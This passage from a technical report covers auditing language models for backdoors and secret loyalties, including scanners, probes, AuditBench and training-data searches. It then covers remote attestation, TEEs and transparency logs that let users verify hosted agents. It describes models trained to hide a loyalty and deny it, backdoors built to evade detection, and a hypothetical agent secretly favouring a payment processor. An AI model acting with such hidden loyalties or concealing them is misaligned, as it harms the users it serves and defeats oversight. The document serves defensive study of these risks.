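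Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that the loyalty appeared less reliably in unfamiliar kinds of conversation, which gave some audits less to find. They also acknowledge that a well-resourced attacker could probably make it more reliable. They tested only black-box methods and suggest that white-box methods may do better.

Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each training mix on a five-point scale of concern. When 12.5% of the mix was there to instil the loyalty, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating came from that 12.5%. At 6.25% it was 3 of 5, and at 3.125% it was 1 of 3. These samples are tiny, but finding a single conversation of this kind would be enough to start an investigation.

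### How many random prompts a test needs

Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 triggers a hidden behaviour, which then appears 70% of the time, as in Lamerton and Roger's models. A random prompt reveals it with probability $q = 0.00001 \times 0.7 = 0.000007$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the number of prompts $n$ must satisfy $1 - (1-q)^n \ge 0.95$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{2.996}{0.000007} \approx 428{,}000.$$

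A computer that produces 100 tokens per second would take about ten days to write 430,000 replies of 200 tokens each. This is feasible for someone who has the weights and a fast machine.

Recognising the behaviour is harder. It would appear about three times in the 428,000 replies. If the software that reviews them wrongly flagged one reply in a thousand, someone would have to find those three among more than 400 false alarms. A payment through a slightly more expensive processor might not be flagged at all, because it would look normal on its own.

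A tester who makes a good guess about the trigger needs far fewer prompts. If the tester suspects that due dates matter and writes prompts about them, and one in a hundred of those prompts triggers the behaviour, about 430 are enough.

### Scanners, probes and automated auditors

Someone who has the weights can also look inside the model while it runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It works because models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, collects 510 continuations under different settings and picks out recurring fragments. It then places each fragment before ordinary prompts and measures whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether the model's output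 becomes more predictable, and whether that output differs from normal. The fragment need not be the exact trigger, since part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. In six models whose backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs. A preference for one payment processor might have neither a fixed trigger phrase nor a fixed output.

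In some cases an auditor can find a backdoor trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a statistic computed from the weights alone to pick out part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. In eight further models built to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall. Even when the method succeeds, it gives the auditor a word to investigate but doesn't identify who benefits from the backdoor.

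To find hidden behaviours with vaguer triggers, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, retrain a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts do not trigger the hidden behaviour, so the imitation does not learn it, and auditors can then examine prompts on which the two models still differ. One test model became romantic when users revealed emotional distress. The method ranks groups of prompts, and it scored 0.75 for this model, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first and a random order scores 0.28. The score measures how well the method shows an auditor where to look, not how often it detects hidden behaviour, and the method depends on the reference model being clean. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger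 defined by its meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other researchers have used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that in controlled experiments such probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case scored higher than a randomly chosen good one more than 99% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probing requires prompts that set off the backdoor, which auditors do not have. This is a strong objection to using probes to inspect a model before use, but a user who runs the model locally could leave a probe on, which might react when a real trigger arrives. Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether probes would work on models trained to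 deceive.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whole investigations. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and could submit ten guesses. These included the right answer in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it used the best tool, which has another model write many openings for the examined model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

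White-box tools, which use access to the weights, improved the results on some of the easier models but did worse than the best tools that needed only inputs and outputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* did better on some AuditBench models by isolating what fine-tuning had changed in the weights, but this method gained almost nothing on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. In a summary of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues list the secret loyalty among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often failed to bring out. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

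A user who cannot find a hidden behaviour might try to remove it by retraining. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments by Anthropic. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that adversarial training, which deliberately provokes bad behaviour in order to correct it, made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a newer technique, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. In theory a malicious trainer could block retraining altogether, though the user would at least notice that it had no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

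### What published training data adds

Many developers publish their models' weights but not the data they trained on. A few publish both, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models. Anyone can then search the data for documents that favour a particular company, without guessing what would trigger the preference. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without telling them the objective. The teams' techniques included analysing the training data, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four found the objective. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied in a model took far more training examples than a simple backdoor, which gives someone searching the data more to find.

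The data are good evidence only if the developer trained the model on them and nothing else. A signed hash commits the developer to one data set but does not prove that the weights came from it. Repeating the training would be the most direct check, but few outsiders could afford it for a large model. Searching the data can also miss problems. Lamerton and Roger's sample of 100 conversations was large enough because at least 3% of each mix was suspect, but any small sample would miss a few hundred documents among billions. They also warn that attackers can write training data that look harmless and still pass on a hidden trait.

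### Testing for loyalty to particular parties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls secret loyalties a serious threat because researchers have already trained open-weight models to have loyalties that black-box audits fail to detect. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The paper considers the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Although auditors cannot list every possible trigger, they can list the parties with the motive and means to influence a model and test for loyalty to each.

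Lamerton and Roger tried a test of this kind on their 7-billion-parameter model. In static audits, knowing the loyalty in full, they replaced the favoured politician with each of four others. The loyal behaviour appeared 18% of the time for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the alternatives. Without that knowledge, an auditor would have to try every combination of party and situation. Testing 100 parties in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations, and the search would still miss any party nobody had thought to include.

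The list is shorter for the bill-paying agent because few companies profit from how it pays. A tester could present the same $80 electricity bill with every combination of ten processors and ten due dates, 20 times each, always offering a free bank transfer as an alternative. That makes 2,000 trials, less than half a per cent of the number that random testing needed. The tester has found the preference if the agent pays one processor's $2.40 fee when the bill is due tomorrow but chooses the bank transfer when it is due next month, and does not do the same for the other nine processors.

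## Verifying a remote machine before sending it data

A model that fits on a home computer may be too weak for the agent's work, in which case the agent has to send the user's mail to someone else's machine. Remote attestation lets a program on the user's device, called the client, check that machine first and obtain a public encryption key whose matching private key exists only inside the machine's trusted execution environment (TEE).

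### The attestation exchange

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, describes such an exchange in Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for the encrypted version of its hosted service, Model Vault. The design by Bodea and colleagues follows nearly the same steps:

1. As the remote machine starts, it measures the firmware, the operating system and the serving software.
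2. The client sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. Software inside the TEE creates a pair of keys for the session and keeps the secret one there.
4. The graphics processor (GPU) signs a report on its own firmware, driver and settings.
5. The main processor signs a report that ties all of these together.
6. The client checks both reports.
7. If every check passes, the client encrypts the prompt to the session's public key and sends it.

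The main processor's report has roughly the form

$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(m,\; v,\; n,\; H(p),\; H(g)\big),$$

where $k$ is a signing key that belongs to the chip, $m$ the measurement, $v$ the firmware version, $n$ the nonce, $p$ the session's public key, $g$ the GPU's report and $H$ a hash function. Each item stops a different attack:

| The client checks that | Without this check, an attacker could |
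|---|---|
| A chain of certificates links the signature to the chip's maker | Write software that imitates a TEE and signs its own reports |
| The firmware is up to date and debugging is off | Exploit a known flaw in a genuine chip, or read its memory with a debugger |
| The measurement is the expected one | Run altered serving software that copies every email |
| The report contains the client's nonce | Replay a report that the machine signed before someone changed its software |
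| The report contains the hash of the public key | Swap in another key and read whatever the client encrypts to it |
| The GPU's report is genuine and matches its hash | Pair a sound main processor with an unprotected GPU and read the prompt there |

The public key also defeats relay attacks. Suppose a hosting company runs one honest machine and one that copies mail. When a client contacts the copying machine, that machine forwards the nonce to the honest one and passes back its report. The signature, measurement and nonce are correct. But the report contains the hash of a key whose private half exists only inside the honest machine, so the copying machine cannot read a prompt encrypted to that key. If it substitutes its own key, that key won't match the hash in the report.

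The agent's replies need the same protection. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a flaw at Venice, a company that resells access to models running in TEEs. The key for encrypting the answer was sent in an unencrypted part of the request that Venice's server rewrote every time. An insider could have inserted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

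Bodea and colleagues checked their protocol with a program that searches for attacks by someone who can read, change or drop any message. They proved that a client who completes the exchange shares a secret key with a genuine machine and that the attacker does not know the key. The proof assumes sound hardware and covers only the protocol, so the code that implements it can still contain simple mistakes. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed Google's library for attested connections (*Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, 2025). One function, which checks whether a connection belongs to the attested machine, reported success even if no attestation had succeeded. The reviewers did not expect this to happen in normal use, but suggested that the function return a failure instead.

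### Who appraises the evidence

Cohere's service has two ways of comparing the report with the expected values, depending on the processor. With AMD processors it uses the "background check" model. The customer runs a small program, a proxy, on their own machine. The proxy sends the nonce, receives the raw report and checks it against AMD's certificates and a list of approved measurements. It also asks an NVIDIA service to compare the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

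With Intel processors, Cohere uses the "passport" model. An outside service, Intel Trust Authority, sends the nonce, appraises the report and issues a signed token. The customer's proxy checks Intel's signature, the approved policy named in the token, and the session key. Tokens expire after a few minutes, so the customer knows the machine passed recently, but not that it has just answered a challenge from the customer.

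The passport model also requires trust in the people who run Intel's service. The customer already has to trust Intel's chips, so the service adds no new company to trust, but it adds new ways for verification to fail. Intel will prove on request that the service ran unmodified code inside Intel TEEs. This helps protect against a rogue operator but doesn't resolve a customer's doubts about Intel itself. The background-check model gives the customer the raw report, which an independent expert can examine later.

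Under both models, Cohere supplies the approved measurements, so a match shows that the machine runs software Cohere approved. Cohere acknowledges that this software can see the customer's text and has to be trustworthy. It says that the server software is open source and that anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements. When the service launched on 16 September, Cohere was still planning to publish the full serving stack, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*.

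### The cost in speed

TEEs avoid the heavy overhead of computing on encrypted data because the model works on readable text inside the protected hardware. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe an attested chat system they built at Stanford on NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing. Attestation took two to six seconds at the start of each chat, and encrypting the messages added only milliseconds.

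The remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the GPU, which includes all data and every command that starts a calculation. The calculations themselves run at normal speed on the GPU. Small models do less work per command, so encryption slows them more. With 4 to 16 requests processed together, which is typical of online chat, a model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5% slower and one with 8 billion about 4.6% slower. Averaged over all the group sizes tested, a 32-billion-parameter model handled only 0.3% fewer queries per second. The slowdown was considerably larger with groups of 32 or more requests.

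Larger models need several GPUs, and the links between them need encryption too. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% in tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on the newer B300 hardware, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. At 7.5%, an answer that took 20 seconds would take 21.6. These are the chip maker's own measurements, but Bodea and colleagues found a loss of less than 3% on an H100. Speed is therefore not a good reason for a provider to withhold attestation from users of large models.

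### What the measurement leaves out

The measurement can miss a settings file that tells the server to log every prompt, just as it can miss a system prompt fetched after start-up. Operators can also leave the protection off. In November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. This exposed a breach at Phala, which sells only TEE-based services. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

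Attackers can also exploit flaws in software that the machine did measure. NEAR AI, another such host, serves models with the open-source program SGLang. One of SGLang's administrative functions can run data sent to it as code, and NEAR AI had not set the password that protects it. Between 6 and 8 November an attacker got through a faulty proxy and ran malicious code inside the TEE. Such an attack would not change a measurement taken at start-up. The company teemoon, which had been publishing reviews of NEAR AI's software since July, flagged the missing password in August but missed both flaws that the attacker combined. Publishing code allows such reviews, but users still depend on someone finding the problem and the host fixing it.

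The measurement may also leave out the model's weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes. A server often fetches them from storage after it starts. If the measurement covers only the serving program, the host can substitute a cheaper model without the client noticing. One remedy is to include the expected hash of the weights in the measured program and have the program reject weights that don't match. Companies that own models also use attestation to protect the weights from the host. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a service that releases the key to encrypted weights only after the machine proves what it is running. This keeps the host from stealing the model, but the user still needs a published hash to know which model is running.

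Even a complete measurement gives users limited assurance when the code is closed. Biderman and colleagues published the expected hash for their system, but it ran on a Microsoft Azure virtual machine whose code outsiders could not read, so they warned that users of the demonstration would have to trust Azure.

The client is another gap, and it may be the largest one for a personal agent. It handles every email before encryption and checks whether a report is acceptable. A provider that also writes the client could release an update that accepts any measurement or uploads a second copy of the mail. Cohere describes its proxy's checks as independent because the proxy runs on the customer's machine, but the customer still has to know what the proxy does. Cohere describes only the server components as open and reproducibly built.

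A client written by someone else reduces this risk. Teemoon makes an Android app for NEAR AI, and the developer Juraj Bednar built a local proxy for Venice. An open-source agent on the user's computer could send its requests through such a proxy.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute lets features on Pixel phones use Gemini models in Google's data centres. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), nobody but the user, not even Google, can see the data. Requests pass through a relay run by an outside company, either Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address. They then go to servers in AMD TEEs and on to TPUs, Google's own AI processors.

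Google's internal systems decide whether to trust the server. The phone's software contains a public key. An internal service called Keystore holds the matching secret key and uses it only for a server with a valid token. Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's machines, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. A successful connection is evidence that Google's systems approved the server, but the phone has not compared the server's measurement with a list that outsiders can inspect.

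Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system between April and September 2025. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, including 15 on the public report. They examined the architecture, the encrypted connections, the frontend server, the address-hiding relay, the log of approved software and the rules on outgoing data. They did not review two parts that a user has to trust, the AMD-based TEE platform and the phone apps that use the service.

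The consultants reported eleven findings. They rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational, and none as high or critical. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker overload a server. The third would let someone link a request to a user by its timing, for example if that user was the only one active or regularly uploaded unusually large documents. Google replied that the number of simultaneous users makes this difficult.

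Some checks relied on Google's cooperation. The consultants watched by screen share while Google crashed three programs, to confirm that crashes do not leave users' data in a file. Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether some programs use configuration files that affect security but do not appear in the software log. At the time, auditors needed access to Google's internal systems to verify anything.

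They concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. They called this unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs and could build a leak into them. That argument is sound for the chips, but their example of how Google might do it involves no change to a chip. In the example, Borg Prime issues a false token to an altered frontend server. Google could close that route by having the phone check the AMD processor's report against a public list. To expose data after that, Google would have to publish the altered server's hash or tamper with the hardware. In a service like Cohere's, the hosting company does not make the chips, so a leak in the hardware would require the chip maker's help.

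Google publishes hashes of the server programs before deploying them, and in 2025 it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. *OpenPcc* (June 2026), a paper on an open alternative, still called Google's assurances difficult to verify, because the code is closed and no compiled program is available to inspect.

### Agents with several parts

A chat service may need only one attested program, but the bill-paying agent also has its own code, a model, perhaps an adapter, stored data and tools, and it may call other agents. Omega, the system that Bodea and colleagues built, attests the platform once and then issues a further report for each task, covering the agent's code, the model, any adapters, the data, the user's policy, the input and the result. If the agent pays a bill twice, the user can show an expert which model handled the email and which rules applied.

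In tests of Omega, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while attesting a task's input and output took about 0.2 seconds. Omega can store most of these results, so a second bill would not require hashing the model again. Agents ran 36% slower on average than in ordinary containers, which give much weaker isolation. The prototype also lacked the hardware privilege levels meant to isolate agents from the rest of the system, so the tests are better evidence of Omega's speed than of its security.

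Bodea and colleagues list attestation of the model as their defence against model backdoors. Attestation stops a host from replacing the intended model with a tampered one but, like a signed hash, it cannot reveal a backdoor that the model's developer put there.

Tools outside the TEE need their own attestation. A bank's ordinary web certificate identifies its server but not the software running on it, so the guarantee doesn't cover a payment request after it leaves the agent. Each attested part also needs an up-to-date expected hash. An agent with five parts that each change once a month would need 60 new hashes a year, and someone would have to examine the software behind each one.

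*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to the parts of an agent on the user's own device. The agent's program, the model and third-party apps each run in a separate protected virtual machine. The parts attest to one another before they exchange data, so a malicious app cannot read the agent's memory. The design added less than 5.15% to the running time. No commercial chip yet had the Arm technology the design needs, so the tests ran on a small development board, where each query took about 98 to 485 seconds. Only the relative slowdown is likely to carry over to future phones.

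AgenTEE is mainly meant to protect the companies that supply the parts. Each virtual machine starts from a public image and proves this to its supplier, who then sends the secret material over an encrypted connection. This material can include the weights, the agent's code and the system prompt. The measurement is therefore the same whether the prompt tells the agent to find the cheapest way to pay or to favour a partner, and the device's owner cannot read the prompt. Adding the prompt's hash to the agent's identity, as Omega does, would distinguish the two prompts, but the user would still need to see the prompt or have someone they trust read it.

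### Attested inference against the three threats

Attestation protects best against other people reading the data. If the chip is sound and the measured software stores nothing, the host cannot read the mail in memory, and a court that orders it to hand over past prompts will get only encrypted text. If the host were ordered to add code that copies the data, the server's measurement would change, and a client that accepts only known measurements would refuse to connect. The designs by Bodea and colleagues and by Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to defend against physical attacks on the hardware.

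Protection against silent updates depends on who approves the measurements. On AMD machines, Cohere's proxy downloads new lists of approved measurements and installs any list with a valid signature from the official release process. A customer who lets this run automatically may never notice an update. A customer who approves each list by hand will notice, but still has less control than someone who has the weights at home. If the host retires the old version, the customer can stop sending data but cannot keep that version running.

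Attestation can expose a covert instruction in the system prompt if the measurement includes the prompt and someone has read it. It does not reveal a preference trained into the weights, and the encryption would also hide the agent's choices from outsiders who might have noticed a pattern.

### Which hosted models offer it

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four large providers in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic documented no confidential inference, which means running models inside TEEs. Google and Amazon sold TEEs for other uses but did not offer them through Vertex AI and Bedrock, their interfaces to hosted models. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and the small loss of speed from using TEEs supports that view.

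OpenAI has since begun to change this, announcing on 25 November a test of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no date for a wider launch, and IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* adds that the company had not disclosed the technical design or the price. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software engineer private computing San Francisco* mentions private inference for ChatGPT and future consumer devices, but people cannot yet choose it for personal use of ChatGPT.

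Anthropic has published a white paper on confidential inference, which *OpenPcc* describes as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy. But in August the company required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has since opened a beta test of a system that looks for misuse while companies keep their own data.

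Providers have a reason to want some access, because the requests that make up a cyberattack may look harmless until someone reads several of them together. OpenAI addresses this with an automated review called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* states that the company sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more. If this works as described, a provider can look for misuse without its staff reading every customer's requests. But The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the review does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

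Some attested services are available to consumers, but only for functions the company chooses. Google's covers certain phone features, Apple has a similar system, and Meta uses one for AI functions in WhatsApp. Cohere offers its encrypted service to businesses at the same price as the ordinary version.

Someone who wants to connect their own agent to an attested model has the widest choice among open-weight models. Phala's *Private Inference* lists GLM 5.3 at several hosts and Qwen3.8-27B at one, Chutes. These hosts are smaller companies, and Phala and NEAR AI both had breaches in November. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software they use, from 2025. For now, a user who wants the strongest closed models has to rely on the provider's promises about data. Those who want attestation have to choose a host carefully and find a client that sends nothing when a check fails.

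## Controlling and detecting changes to the software and the model

Even with a careful host and a strict client, a user has to deal with updates. Each inspection covers one version, and the next day the provider may change the model, the system prompt, the serving software or the rule that decides which model answers a request.

### Changes that users did and did not hear about

OpenAI began replacing the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about a day. Within a week, users went from the old model to the new one, then to the new one with a different prompt, and then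 back to the old one.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged the update but explained little. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) relayed the company's short description on 26 April and noted that there was no official changelog. OpenAI later explained that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

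In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a model they had not chosen was answering some emotional messages. OpenAI had written earlier that month that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. After users complained, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that a router was choosing the model for each message and that ChatGPT would name the model if asked.

Anthropic announced one kind of switching when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the service passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Users see a message when this happens. *Behold Mythos!* recounts that Anthropic at first made answers about building advanced AI worse, by methods such as modifying the prompt,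 without notifying the user. The company had described the practice in the model's system card, a long technical document. After sharp criticism, it replaced the hidden degradation with a refusal or a visible switch.

The system card let critics find the practice and object to it. But a person who got a poor answer could not tell from the conversation whether Anthropic had degraded it or the question was hard.

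According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users currently see a notice after a switch and a label naming the model that answered. If they turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. The safety checks that trigger a switch cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and content from connected services, so an email from a stranger could change which model handles the rest of an agent's task. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that at least 95% of early sessions ran without a switch. If 5% of sessions switched, an agent that ran one session a day would switch about 18 times a year, though paying bills should trigger the checks less often than security research does.

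A provider's promise to announce changes does not help with changes that the provider has not noticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In three incidents on X the same year, the chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts, which its developer attributed to rogue employees or bad updates.

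### The chain that makes an update visible

Users can learn of software updates without relying on announcements if five things are in place:

1. The provider publishes the source code of each version.
2. Anyone can compile that source and get the provider's binary, bit for bit (a reproducible build).
3. The server's hardware measures the binary it loads and signs the measurement.
4. The provider enters the measurement in a public transparency log.
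5. The client on the user's device looks for the signed measurement in the log and sends nothing if it is missing.

A provider must then publish the hash of any version that copies mail before running it, and anyone who reads the source can find the copying code.

Logs commonly store their entries in a Merkle tree, where each hash covers the two hashes below it. For four entries $e_1$ to $e_4$ with hashes $h_i = H(e_i)$, the operator publishes the root

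$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big).$$

To prove that $e_3$ is in the log, the operator sends $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)$. The client computes $h_3$ itself, combines the three values and checks that the result is $R$. A proof for a log with $n$ entries contains about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or 20 for a million entries, so a phone can check an entry without downloading the log.

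WhatsApp's Private Processing shows how incomplete measurement can let tampering go undetected. Meta built it to run AI functions such as message summaries inside TEEs. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed it before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one, the server loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken its measurement, so an insider at Meta could have added a line that loaded malicious code without changing the measurement. In another, the measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. An attacker could have used these tables to add a fake device with access to protected memory.

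Meta fixed both problems. It resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and explained why it left eight minor ones. Full reproducibility was still difficult. Without it, a provider could publish harmless source code and run something else, and outsiders would have to reverse engineer the binary to find out what it does. The blogger deeglaze describes a substitute in *Transparency has value*. The provider publishes the source together with the exact build tools, so that people can trust where the binary came from even if a second build differs slightly, but someone still has to vouch that the build ran as described.

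If the client does not require a log entry, the provider can approve a special version for one person. WhatsApp's client checks measurements against a third-party ledger, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). The system's transparency proofs, which NCC Group (2025) reviewed, cover both the software and the language models' prompts. Changing a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour as much as changing its code, so a log for agents should include both.

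An operator can deceive even a client that checks the log by keeping two logs. Suppose the operator shows researchers 40 releases but sends one user's phone a log with the same 40 and a 41st that copies mail. Each log is consistent with its own past, and every Merkle proof succeeds. Someone can detect the deception only by comparing the phone's root with the researchers' root. Apple forbids such conflicting views in the website certificate logs that its devices accept, but enforcing that rule requires a way to detect violations.

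Independent witnesses can sign each new log root after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If the phone requires signatures from three of five witnesses, the operator cannot show it a separate log without the help of at least three. When Apple opened its AI log to researchers in October 2024, a commenter on Hacker News' *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* asked the company to add such signatures. Microsoft's Signing Transparency service instead builds on a framework that spreads the log over several machines and runs it inside TEEs, according to IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025).

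### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built its cloud service for AI requests around this chain. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, from 2024, sets five requirements:

- **Stateless computation:** the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** technical barriers enforce the privacy promises, so that they do not depend on company policy.
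- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's staff have no way into a running server, even during an outage.
- **Non-targetability:** nobody can go after a chosen user's data without a broad attack on the whole system.
- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run what they inspected.

#### Routing that cannot single out a user

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might take over a few servers, and tries to stop that attacker from steering a particular person's requests to them. An outside company relays each request to hide the device's IP address. A single-use credential shows that the request comes from a valid device without identifying it. Apple can issue these credentials through blind signatures, in which the signer signs a value without seeing it. The system that assigns requests to servers receives only the information needed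 to choose a model, and offers the device a small set of servers. The device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

Small details can undo this protection. Two findings in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) concern keys in a similar design. If an operator gives one person a unique key, any request that uses it identifies that person.

How much the routing helps also depends on how many requests a person sends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 servers, each device encrypts a request to ten of them at random, and an attacker secretly controls one. The attacker can read 0.1% of requests. Someone who sends one request a day has a 31% chance of exposing at least one over a year ($1 - 0.999^{365}$). An agent that sends 20 a day would almost certainly expose at least one, and about seven on average. The attacker could not target a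 particular user in advance, but might identify them afterwards from what a request contains. In June 2024, Trail of Bits' *PCC* pointed out that Apple can remove identifying details from the routing data but not from the request itself. For example, a request that includes an electricity bill could reveal the user's name and address.

#### From log entry to first inspection

Apple enters the measurement of every release in an append-only log. A device encrypts requests only to servers whose attested measurements match a logged release. Apple also publishes each release's binary, within 90 days of the log entry or once related software updates are available, whichever comes first. At the latest, inspection would proceed like this:

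| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Apple logs the release. Devices can start sending data to servers that run it. |
| 90 | Apple publishes the binary. A researcher hashes it, compares the result with the log and begins the inspection. |
| 174 | The researcher finishes, if the work takes 12 weeks, the effort that Trail of Bits put into WhatsApp's system. |

At 20 requests a day, the agent would have sent 1,800 before any outsider could open the software, and 3,480 before the inspection ended. Both numbers could be lower, because Apple may publish the software much sooner than day 90 and a researcher who knows the previous release can concentrate on the differences. The log still helps during the wait, because Apple has already committed to a hash. If Apple ran a harmful release and later published a clean binary in its place, the binary would not match that hash.

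#### What critics asked and what Apple has answered

Trail of Bits praised the design but questioned how much outsiders could check. Nobody yet knew which code Apple would release or what its servers' operating logs would record, and researchers might have to reverse-engineer any code Apple withheld. Apple also "effectively owns the attestation keys", so the signed statements about its servers depend on Apple's honesty. If Apple ever trained models on the system, the weights could retain traces of users' data.

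Apple answered several of these points in October 2024 with *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, which announced a Virtual Research Environment that runs the server software on a Mac with only minor changes. Researchers can use it to list the releases, check the log's consistency, download binaries and modify the software to study it. Apple also released the source code of some components, including the program that checks attestations on the user's device and another that filters what the servers may log. Apple offered up to \$1 million for the most serious kind of flaw and up to \$100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

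Apple requires that user data be used only to answer the request, which rules out training on it, and researchers can inspect the binaries for code that breaks this rule. However, the research environment runs demonstration models, so it is of little use for finding out whether a production model favours a particular payment company.

Apple has released the source code for only part of the system. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple offers no reproducible build, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the published source matches what the servers run. This is true of the source code, but researchers can match the binary to the log and study the binary directly, which takes more work and skill than reading source.

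#### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to computers that Google owns. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that these servers handle the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and agents' use of tools. They combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip.

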